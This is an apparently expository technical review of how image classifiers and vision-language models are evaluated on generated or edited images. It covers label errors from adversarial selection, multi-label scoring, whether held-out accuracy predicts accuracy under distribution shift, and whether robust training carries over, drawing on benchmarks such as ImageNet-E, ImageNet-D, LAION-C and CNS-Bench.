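For visual question answering, the search starts from a human-written caption of the photograph and uses a vision-language model, Gemma-4 12B, as the surrogate. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is a physical object, so that the detector could look for it. They left out questions about colours, rooms, sides, times and counts, because the edits could change those answers.

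### How far accuracy fell

Accuracy fell by about 45% on five classification datasets and by about 23% in visual question answering, where the largest drop was about 41%. The tests cover nine image classifiers and eight vision-language models. The researchers also ran two side experiments averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, one comparing image generators and the other comparing language models for the perplexity filter. Both include the default settings, so the two columns below should match.

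| Depth | Mean accuracy, generator experiment | Mean accuracy, filter experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The 7.6-point gap at depth 3 may come from different source images. Either way, accuracy falls steeply as edits accumulate. The first round may have barely lowered accuracy here, since 77% is about what Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored on ordinary photographs. But the researchers also report large drops at depth 1 in another comparison.

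Changing the filter's language model barely affected the results, but changing the image generator had a large effect at depth 1. Accuracy there was 61.3% with PixArt-Σ, almost 16 points lower than with SDXL. At depth 3 the difference was under three points. A score after one round therefore partly reflects the choice of generator.

Pictures chosen for their effect on ResNet-50 also lowered the accuracy of the other eight classifiers, which had played no part in the search, and searches with five other surrogates gave similar drops. Transfer needed checking because a search can overfit to its surrogate. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that language test sets built this way were harder for every model, but especially hard for the model used to build them. Testers should therefore leave the surrogate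 out when they rank models. ResNet-50 is one of the four classifiers in the averages above, so it may have lowered them.

To compare the three axes, Sivakumar and colleagues ran separate searches starting from 268 photographs, with EVA-02, a vision transformer, as the surrogate. Subject edits alone lowered accuracy almost as much as edits chosen freely from all three axes, while adjective and context edits lowered it less. The comparison used only one surrogate and a small sample, but it suggests that most of the difficulty comes from adding other things to the scene.

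Robust training gave no significant protection. Three ResNet-50s, one trained on adversarial perturbations and two trained with methods meant to handle shifts in the data, had low accuracy at every depth.

### Pictures without the labelled object

The detector is the only safeguard against wrong labels, so its errors matter. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures, about 100 each, for the labelled object and agreed with the detector on 521. The detector rejected 99 pictures that contained the object and passed 79 that did not.

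The supplement gives the detector's precision as 84%, meaning that 84% of the pictures it passed (about 415) contained the object and 16% (about 79) did not. (The main text calls this figure recall, but that would imply that the detector correctly rejected only one picture.) The check therefore reduced the share of pictures without the object from about 26% to 16%. However, about 514 of the 699 pictures contained the object, so a program that passed every picture would have agreed with the people on about 514, almost as many as the detector's 521.

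The 16% seems to describe candidates, before the search picks the hardest. Picking can raise it. A picture with no dragonfly in it will usually give a high loss for "dragonfly", and the search looks for high loss. In the worst case, such a picture always wins. If 16% of candidates lack the object and the errors are independent, the chance that the selected picture lacks it is

1 − 0.84^k

for k candidates. This is illustrative arithmetic, not a measured rate:

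| Candidates that pass the detector | Selected pictures without the object, worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 10 | 83% |

On ImageNet, the search produced 178,170 pictures from 9,950 photographs, or five or six per photograph at each depth. These are probably all the candidates that passed the detector. The share without the object could be close to 16% if the reported accuracies cover all of them, but much higher if they cover only the hardest of each group. Under a milder assumption than the worst case, in which a picture without the object is three times as likely to be selected as any one picture with it, the share would be about 30% with five candidates.

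The measured accuracies limit how many pictures can lack the object. If a classifier never answers "dragonfly" when there is no dragonfly, an accuracy of 77.0% at depth 1 means that at most 23% of the pictures lack one, which rules out the worst case for five candidates. At depth 3, an accuracy of 24.0% allows up to 76%. With the correction for wrong labels described earlier, that 24.0% becomes 29% if 16% of the pictures lack the object, 34% if 30% do, and 57% if 58% do. A large drop probably remains at depth 3 under any of these assumptions, but its size is very uncertain.

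Later rounds could make this problem worse. If the search selects a picture because the dragonfly is missing, it also keeps the caption that made SDXL leave the dragonfly out, and every later caption has to preserve that edit. A tester should therefore have people check a sample of the selected pictures at each depth.

Sivakumar and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the difficulty is real. The first is a control in which SDXL generated pictures from the unedited caption. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% and sometimes rose, which is good evidence that classifiers don't fail simply because the pictures are synthetic. The control does not test the effect of selection, though, because nobody picked the hardest of several unedited pictures.

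The edits also transfer to other models, which shows that the search found more than the quirks of one ResNet-50. But some of this transfer could come from wrong labels, because if an image labeled "dragonfly" contains no dragonfly, every model that correctly finds none will be marked wrong.

### Pictures with two right answers

A picture's label can also be doubtful when the labelled object is present, because the picture also contains something else that the classifier has learned to name. Subject edits deliberately create such pictures. To find edits that many models handle poorly, the researchers searched for the pictures that were hardest for all six surrogate models, then tested three other models on them.

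| Added element | Pictures that all six surrogates rated hardest | Change in accuracy of the three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloon | 569 | −11.9 points |
| Telephone booth | 166 | −9.4 |
| Ceiling | 78 | −3.0 |
| Chandelier | 114 | −2.4 |
| Room | 353 | −2.2 |

"Balloon" is an ImageNet class, and a telephone booth closely resembles the class "pay-phone". The other three additions are not classes, and they lowered accuracy much less. This may be because many of the new errors correctly named the added object. Five additions are too few to confirm this, and a balloon may also lower accuracy simply because it is large and colourful.

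In the study of the 699 pictures, people could answer that they saw the labelled object, the object the model had named, both or neither. The number of "both" answers would show how often an answer counted as an error was defensible, but the researchers report only the agreement with the detector. Questions can also have two good answers, such as "which animal is this?" after an edit adds a dog beside a horse.

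Scoring rules have changed how large a drop in accuracy appears before. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) re-examined ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built to imitate the original test set. With one accepted label per picture, 315 models scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation images. When any valid label counted, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and was below one point for 78 models.

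Their explanation is that about 48% of the ImageNetV2 pictures have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the originals. However, different groups annotated the two sets, and an earlier study they cite found much closer rates, 34.4% and 30.0%, in samples of 1,000. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted more labels, the correction overstates how much of the gap came from the scoring.

When an edit adds an object to a picture, the simplest remedy is to accept that object as a second label and report accuracy with and without it. But if the edit puts a balloon beside a dragonfly, the answer "balloon" would then count as correct even from a model that can no longer recognise the dragonfly. Anzaku and colleagues use a stricter method that takes a model's k best guesses for a picture with k valid labels. Here k is 2, and a model that can recognise both objects should name both.

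They tested this on PatchML, a set of pictures that each combine two to nine cut-out objects on a black background. Classifiers trained with one label per picture could often name several of the objects. This ability varied widely between models, and those with the best ordinary accuracy were not the best at it. One of the top ten models on PatchML ranked 81st by ordinary accuracy. If a model ranks "dragonfly" second after "balloon", it has probably recognised the dragonfly but is marked wrong because it ranked the other object first.

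### Checking the pictures after the selection

Two older test sets also select pictures that models get wrong, but people inspected the pictures afterwards. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built one of them, ImageNet-A, from ordinary web photographs and described it in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, for example, and removed all that a pair of ResNet-50 models could classify, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and chose 80 of these by hand.

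The graduate students who did this memorised the classes so that they could reject pictures showing more than one class. The researchers also limited the set to 200 classes and avoided those that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". They estimate that people classify about 90% of the final set correctly.

Even this may not have removed all the concentrated label errors. Volkov and colleagues took pictures on which two strong models agreed and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. The rate was 14.8% for ImageNet-A and 2.6% for ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes with corrected labels. This increase was larger than for any of the five other test sets they examined. Some of it may come from mistakes that the two models share, since ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen to be hard.

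Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to generated pictures in *ImageNet-D*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. They kept only the pictures that four surrogate models all misclassified. Students and then paid workers checked that each picture showed the labelled object and no other class. The final set has 4,835 pictures, probably less than 5% of those generated.

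CLIP classified one of its pictures, a plunger on a badminton court, as "tennis racket". People had checked that the picture showed only one class, so this looks like a real error caused by the background, unlike an answer of "balloon" for a picture that contains a balloon.

Average accuracy on edited images can differ greatly from accuracy on the hardest edits found by a search. A large CLIP model classified 95.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds correctly before the selection, compared with 74.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A smaller CLIP model, which was not a surrogate, scored 21.9% on the selected set. Quoted alone, the first and last figures would support opposite conclusions about whether CLIP is robust to unusual backgrounds.

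Zhang and colleagues also applied the same selection to unedited ImageNet photographs, a comparison that the Goldilocks study lacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs that the surrogates misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 11.1 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 49.7 | 41.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

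(LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models. They only had to choose between the right class and one wrong class, so guessing would give 50%.)

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures on synthetic pictures transfer to new models about as well as failures on natural ones. The comparison also shows that selection alone can lower accuracy by more than 50 points, although wrong labels in ImageNet probably contribute to the drop. A low score on pictures chosen because models failed on them is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the edits made the pictures hard.

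A matching control for the Goldilocks search would start from "a photo of a dragonfly", generate ten pictures without any edits, apply the same detector and keep the picture with the highest loss. If accuracy were still much lower on the edited pictures than on the control pictures, and people had confirmed the labels in both sets, the edits would be the likely cause.

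## Whether held-out accuracy or robust training predicts accuracy on edited images

Held-out accuracy is a fairly safe guide to which ImageNet classifier will get the most edited images right, but a much weaker guide to how much an edit will lower a model's accuracy. There is little support for assuming that a model trained to withstand one kind of change will also cope better with others. Developers may hope to use these shortcuts instead of testing on edited images, because making, checking and scoring the images takes a lot of work.

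### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for held-out accuracy began with ImageNetV2, the imitation of the ImageNet test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* gives a formula that predicts a model's new top-1 accuracy from its old one, in percent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the most accurate model tested, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The formula gives 42.5% and 71.8%. The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. The researchers recovered the old accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, so the new pictures seem to be mostly harder examples of the same kind. A close fit is less surprising for this mild shift than it would be for an edit that puts a dog on a checkerboard.

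Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy under a shift. To straighten the plots, they replaced each accuracy with its probit, z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains.

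| Held-out images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | The same with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
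| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The rendered-object dataset is the most similar to an edited test set, although its task was to estimate an object's pose. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, and rarely off it. But even when R² is high across models of very different quality, held-out accuracy can be a poor predictor among models of similar quality, which are usually the ones a developer has to choose between.

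### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified world of two classes. Each picture is a list of d numbers. The classes have their centres at μ and −μ, and the pictures scatter around them with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the probit accuracy

z = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Substituting the new values gives

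z_shifted = (α/γ) · z + (β / (γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term depends on how far the shift points along the classifier's weights θ. If d is large, a random shift direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero.

The formula also shows why more accurate models tend to lose fewer points. With a slope of 0.8, a model at 84.1% falls to 78.8%, a loss of 5.3 points, while a model at 97.7% falls to 94.5%, a loss of 3.2. The same formula gives both losses, so the smaller one doesn't mean the second model has learned anything specific to the shift.

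The assumption that Δ points in a random direction is doubtful for edited images. A tester who replaces backgrounds because classifiers rely on them has picked a direction that many classifiers' weights share. A tester who searches for the hardest edit goes further and uses a model to choose Δ. Miller and colleagues list this as one of three cases in which the line can break down, along with a change in the pattern of the scatter and extra training data that contains information about the shift.

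### Effective robustness

A model may do well under a shift just because it is good at everything. To separate this from robustness proper, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses effective robustness, which is accuracy under the shift beyond what held-out accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = A_shifted − L(A_held-out)

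L is the line fitted to standard models that had no special robustness training. A model on the line scores zero, however accurate it is. The three examples below are for models on ImageNetV2. They use the formula above as L and accuracies that Li and colleagues report in *ImageNet-E*.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, measured | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
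| ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 65.8% | 65.7% | −0.1 points |
| CLIP without ImageNet training | 68.3% | 55.6% | 61.9% | +6.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | +0.8 |

Fine-tuning improved CLIP on both test sets but removed most of its effective robustness. The fine-tuned version is still the better choice for a developer who only wants accuracy on images like those in ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general.

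Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, predicted robustness to natural changes weakly at best. Training on more diverse data was the only method that helped with several natural changes.

### When higher held-out accuracy predicts nothing, or worse

Held-out accuracy had little linear relationship with accuracy on tissue samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% on the new samples. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging. Strong data augmentation narrowed the spread but did not remove it. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images, R² rose to 0.93,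 as their theory predicts.

The relation can even reverse. Suppose a classifier can judge by shape, which is right 90% of the time everywhere, or by background, which is right 95% of the time on held-out pictures and 60% after an edit. If it uses the background for a share w of the pictures, then

held-out accuracy = 90% + 5% × w

edited accuracy = 90% − 30% × w

Each point gained on the held-out set now costs six points on the edited one, and a developer who selects by held-out accuracy will choose the worst model for edits. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each rule is equally reliable on whichever pictures it handles.)

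In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on out-of-distribution data can fall as held-out accuracy rises, and they found this in several real datasets. They conclude that many robustness studies, because they use held-out accuracy to decide which version of a model to keep, discard their most robust models before testing them wherever the relation is negative.

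Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features (details irrelevant to the class) can together be enough to make held-out accuracy negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. For example, a model that memorises mislabelled photographs has to tell them apart by some irrelevant detail, which does little harm until a shift changes such details.

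In Li and colleagues' results, fine-tuning CLIP raised its accuracy by 12.9 points on ImageNet and from 62.1% to 77.2% on ImageNet-E, a set of edited animal photographs. But its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.0% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings and other renditions, and from 50.1% to 35.3% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. In this comparison, accuracy on edited animal photographs rose with held-out accuracy while accuracy on renditions fell, so results on one kind of change should not be used to predict results on the other.

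### Shifts that the training data already contain

Tests of robustness to new conditions assume that the model did not see those conditions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this no longer holds for models trained on huge collections of web pictures. They searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with noise, blur and the other corruptions in ImageNet-C. For changes of style, they cite earlier work that found overlap between LAION-400M and the usual test sets. A high score on these tests may therefore show that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of images, or only that it saw similar ones in training.

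LAION-C, a proposed replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The test applies each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, which gives about 131,000 images. By a statistical measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40. Nine models trained on LAION pictures also differed much more in accuracy on LAION-C, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on older tests.

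That spread is weaker evidence of novelty than the distance. Li, Klein and colleagues adjusted the distortions so that either people or a ViT-B would fall to chance at the highest strength, and a test designed to run from easy to impossible will usually separate models well. A picture can also be hard without being unfamiliar. Finding blurred pictures in the training data doesn't show how much they raised a model's score on blurred tests. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them.

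To measure the effect of direct exposure, they fine-tuned a very large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six distortions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
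| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The two versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures but 43 points apart on pictures with stickers. A tester who knew only their held-out scores would think the slightly higher-scoring version was the safer choice.

Training on similar distortions probably does not fully explain recent progress. On these unusual distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory, and most of the models had presumably not been trained on anything similar.

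The problem is probably worse for edited test sets than for LAION-C. Image generators also learn from web pictures, so a web-trained classifier may have seen thousands of pictures like the snow and cartoons they draw. Effective robustness is also harder to interpret, because its baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet, for which ImageNet's test pictures are held-out data from the same source. For CLIP, ImageNet is itself a kind of distribution shift. A tester who compares CLIP with a ResNet should therefore say which data each model learned from, and should not attribute the difference to CLIP's design.

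### Sixteen models on the same edited photographs

Li and colleagues tested 16 models on *ImageNet-E*, enough for a rough check of the claim on edited images. The table orders the models by accuracy on the 4,352 unedited photographs. The average drop covers ten edits and excludes the control. The last column compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) before and after editing. For example, ResNet-50 gets 92.7% of the unedited photographs right and 7.3% wrong, which gives odds of 12.7. Editing lowers its odds to 3.3, which divides them by 3.8.

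| Model | Original accuracy | Average drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 7.3 points | 3.3 |
| Swin-S | 96.2% | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1% | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Swin-B | 96.0% | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| ResNeSt-101 | 95.5% | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 95.4% | 12.6 | 4.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 95.0% | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| ViT-S | 94.1% | 13.2 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.0% | 15.2 | 4.2 |
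| CLIP, fine-tuned | 93.7% | 18.3 | 4.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.9% | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| DenseNet-169 | 92.4% | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1% | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 80.0% | 19.1 | 2.6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well one ranking predicts another. Rank the models by original accuracy and by average drop, both from low to high, and let D be the difference between a model's two ranks. For n models,

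r = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 1,280.5 / (16 × 255) = −0.88

The more accurate models tend to lose fewer points, and the correlation between original accuracy and points lost is still −0.88 without the two CLIP models. The rank correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the edited images is 0.93. On this evidence, held-out accuracy is a good way to choose a model for edited photographs of animals if the candidates differ widely.

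Among models with similar held-out accuracy, its usefulness as a predictor varies. For the seven models with at least 95.3% original accuracy, r is −0.83, but for the eight between 92% and 95%, it is −0.17. Restricting the range weakens any correlation, and eight models is a small sample. Still, a developer choosing from that middle group would learn very little from the held-out scores. ResNet-101 is 1.6 points more accurate than DenseNet-169 on the original images but loses 1.3 points more on edited images, so its lead there is only 0.3 points.

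Among the 14 models other than CLIP, the more accurate ones are no more robust when robustness is measured by the change in the odds of a correct answer. Editing divides these odds by between 3.3 and 4.5, and the rank correlation of this factor with original accuracy is 0.01. The more accurate models lose fewer points because they started with fewer wrong answers, like the model at 97.7% in the example above. It is therefore much safer to say that better classifiers are right more often on edited images than to say that they have learned to ignore the edits.

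### Two models with nearly equal scores

AugMix is a training method that blends several altered copies of each picture. A ResNet-50 trained with it scores 93.5% on the original photographs, and the fine-tuned CLIP scores 93.7%. With 4,352 photographs, each score has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the held-out test doesn't show which model is more accurate. But on the edited images, CLIP's accuracy falls by 18.3 points and the AugMix model's by 14.7.

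A line shows which of the two is unusual. Fitted to the 14 models other than CLIP, it is

edited accuracy = 2.59 × original accuracy − 162.75

with accuracies in percent. It predicts 79.9% for the fine-tuned CLIP, which scores 75.4%. The shortfall of 4.5 points is about three times the typical distance of the 14 models from the line. For the AugMix model, the line predicts 79.4% and the measured figure is 78.8%.

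Li and colleagues suggest that some of CLIP's capacity goes to other kinds of robustness, but their results point at least as much to the particular fine-tuned model as the cause. A larger CLIP that they also list scores 97.0% on the original images and 88.5% on the edited ones, almost exactly what the line predicts. Dünkel and colleagues tested another fine-tuned CLIP of the smaller size on *CNS-Bench*, their test with sliders for weather and style, and it had the lowest total error of all their models.

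### Rankings that depend on the edit and its strength

Without fine-tuning, CLIP loses more accuracy on average than any other model in the *ImageNet-E* comparison, but it loses very little on *CNS-Bench*. The table gives accuracy in percent at three slider scales, averaged over 14 styles and kinds of weather. Total error compares a model's errors with AlexNet's, and relative error compares only the increase in errors with AlexNet's increase. Lower is better for both.

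| Model | No edit | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 | Total error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 89 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 88 | 79 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, not fine-tuned | 87 | 87 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet only | 87 | 82 | 69 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

CLIP and the ordinary ViT-B are equally accurate on the unedited images but differ by 12 points on the edited ones, so accuracy on the unedited images did not predict the gap. CLIP's training data probably contained many drawings and snowy scenes, and CLIP was also used to filter the edited images, which may favour it.

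Dünkel and colleagues call ConvNeXt-B less robust than DeiT3-B because ConvNeXt-B has a higher relative error, although it is at least as accurate at every slider scale. These averages give a developer no reason to prefer DeiT3-B unless the conditions of use are harsher than the strongest edits, where DeiT3-B might become the more accurate model.

For single shifts, the models' ranking can change with the strength of the shift, as it did for the ordinary ViT under the painting style. Under the cartoon style, the models rank the same by accuracy drop at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied when their one-sigma intervals overlap. This is a lenient standard for declaring a difference, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance.

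They also found that larger DeiT3 models were no more robust than smaller ones after controlling for held-out accuracy. But the choice of held-out set matters. All five sizes score 91% or 92% on the test's own unedited pictures, so those scores would not have predicted the models' order at the strongest setting, where accuracy rises steadily with size from 77% to 81%.

### Whether training for one kind of robustness carries over

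Li and colleagues tested AugMix and several other training methods with a ResNet-50. Adversarial training trains the network on the most damaging tiny change to each picture. Stylised training repaints the pictures so that texture becomes unreliable, and debiased training combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and teaches both labels. ANT adds tuned noise, and DeepAugment distorts pictures with another neural network. RN50-T, the last version in the table, combines many standard alterations. The predictions come from the line for the 14 models.

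| Training | Original accuracy | Edited, predicted | Edited, measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% | 77.3% | 77.0% | −0.3 points |
| Stylised | 91.6% | 74.4% | 74.6% | +0.2 |
| ANT | 91.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | +0.4 |
| DeepAugment | 92.9% | 77.8% | 77.6% | −0.2 |
| Debiased | 93.3% | 79.0% | 79.1% | +0.1 |
| AugMix | 93.5% | 79.4% | 78.8% | −0.6 |
| RN50-T | 94.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | +0.6 |

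None of these methods moves the network more than 0.6 points from the line, so their effective robustness on *ImageNet-E* is close to zero. Some of them improve accuracy on edited images, RN50-T most of all, but by about as much as expected from their higher held-out accuracy.

Training has some effects that the average doesn't show. AugMix reduces the drop on busier backgrounds from 13.4 points to 8.4, but barely changes the drop for animals that fill 5% of the picture (21.4 points, compared with 21.3). Stylised training improves results on ImageNet-C's corruptions, but the network loses 24.2 points on the small animals, about three more than the standard network. Li and colleagues suspect that it relies too much on shape. In one picture, it mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn, which has a similar outline but a quite different texture. The network also loses 42.8 points on a background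 of Chinese trigrams, compared with 28.4 for the standard network.

The table omits the adversarially trained network because its accuracy on the original images, 82.0%, is far below the range of the fitted line. This network loses 19.0 points on average, compared with 15.7 for the standard one, and does worse when trained with larger perturbations. It loses less than the standard network only when the edit makes the background plainer. But its odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.7, compared with 3.8 for the standard network, so whether it counts as less robust depends on whether the drop is measured in points or odds. Its accuracy after editing is lower, at 63.0% compared with 77.0%. Robust training also offered no significant protection in the search for the hardest edits.

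### Repairing a weakness with edited training images

The obvious remedy for a network that relies too much on backgrounds is to train it on pictures of objects with their backgrounds swapped. Li and colleagues tried this with 8,781 training pictures that had masks, about 0.7% of ImageNet's training set. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | Repaired ResNet-50 | Gain |
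|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5 | 79.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.5 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.6 | 40.7 | 1.1 |
| Sketches | 27.5 | 29.4 | 1.9 |
| *ImageNet-E* | 83.7 | 85.0 | 1.3 |

The repaired network is better on every test, a welcome result from so few pictures, but it isn't clear that the repair fixed the fault it was meant to fix. The gain on edited images is no larger than on ordinary ones, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 falls from −0.1 to −0.3. A breakdown by edit would help, because the average also covers size, position and rotation and could hide a large gain on backgrounds. It would also help to have a second network trained for just as long on the same pictures with their original backgrounds.

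*Does Feasibility Matter?* (Liu, Bader and Kim, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP on real photographs of pets, aircraft and cars, along with five generated edits of each photograph that changed the background, colour or texture. Real photographs alone gave an average accuracy of 90.8%. Adding background edits raised it to about 92.4%, with most of the gain on aircraft, while adding colour or texture edits changed it by no more than 0.3 points. Whether the new background was plausible, such as a lake shore behind a terrier, or absurd, such as an oil rig, made little difference.

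Their explanation is that colour and texture often help to define the class, whereas the background does not. The problem of label-preserving edits therefore also arises in training. If a certain car model doesn't come in blue, teaching a network to accept blue ones may remove a useful clue. In a further test with land birds and water birds, where a network may rely on the background as a clue, plausible background edits added 7.2 points and implausible ones added 8.8.

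Scores on these tests mostly reflect ordinary accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and their generated pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%, while its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%. This clearly departs from the usual trend, in which accuracy on shifted tests rises with accuracy on ImageNet. But Dünkel and colleagues modelled their eight styles on ImageNet-R, so the training pictures included cartoons, sculptures and tattoos much like those in the test. The experiment is good evidence that training on generated styles helps a network recognise objects in real ones, but it doesn't show whether training on cartoons helps with snow or with a dog that fills 5% of the frame.

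To find out, a tester would leave whole edit categories out of training. For each category i, train one network on edits of that kind, and train a control network for the same time on unedited pictures. Then test both on every category j:

carry-over from i to j = (gain on edits of kind j) − (gain on unedited images)

Each gain is the edited network's accuracy minus the control's. With the eight categories used here, this requires nine networks and gives 64 gains. The eight in which i equals j show whether the training worked, and the other 56 show whether it carried over to other categories. Some of the 56 may well be negative. When Sarkar trained a network to ignore the background and light direction, its measured sensitivity to camera angle rose sharply. A test limited to backgrounds and light would have recorded only the improvement.

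## From edited images to a claim about use in the world

Suppose a tester edits snow into 1,000 photographs, finds that a model loses only two percentage points of accuracy, and reports that the model is robust to snow. That claim also covers snowy photographs that nobody has taken yet, so it follows from the test only if four premises hold.

| Premise | What would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
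| The tester knows the correct label after each edit | People check a sample of the finished images | The snow hides the dog |
| The changes occur where people will use the model | A sample of pictures from that place | The edit puts planets around a dragonfly |
| The model responds to edited images as it would to real ones | Control edits and matching real photographs | The generator leaves traces, or real snow brings other difficulties |
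| The result weights each change by its frequency or the cost of its errors | Counts and costs from the place of use | A plain average treats a rare change like a common one |

Label checks can show how many labels are wrong. It is also fairly easy to find out whether a change occurs in use by looking through pictures from the place where the model is used. If none of 300 randomly chosen pictures shows snow, we can be 95% confident that snow appears in fewer than 1% of pictures from that place, provided the sample covers the whole year.

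It is much harder to show that a model responds to edited images as it would to real ones. The direct check requires real photographs of the same condition, and testers often edit images because they have too few such photographs. Foggy Driving, a set of real driving scenes in fog, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). With that many images, Hoeffding's margin on a classifier's accuracy would be 13.5 points.

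### Generated weather and real weather

Dünkel and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between generated weather and the real photographs in OOD-CV, which they describe as the only real dataset with accurate labels for individual kinds of weather. Their ResNet-50 stayed near 95% accuracy in mild generated weather. It did better at every slider scale than on the real photographs, even at 3.0, which is beyond the strongest setting in the published test.

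The researchers believe that other differences in the real photographs explain the gap. If so, the generated images may measure the effect of snow correctly and still overstate how well the model will do on a snowy day.

Tests on synthetic images can also underestimate how well a model handles real ones. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models that take images and text generally found synthetic scenes harder than real ones. The researchers suggest this may be because the synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds and relative sizes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, and may also have differed from the models' training data.

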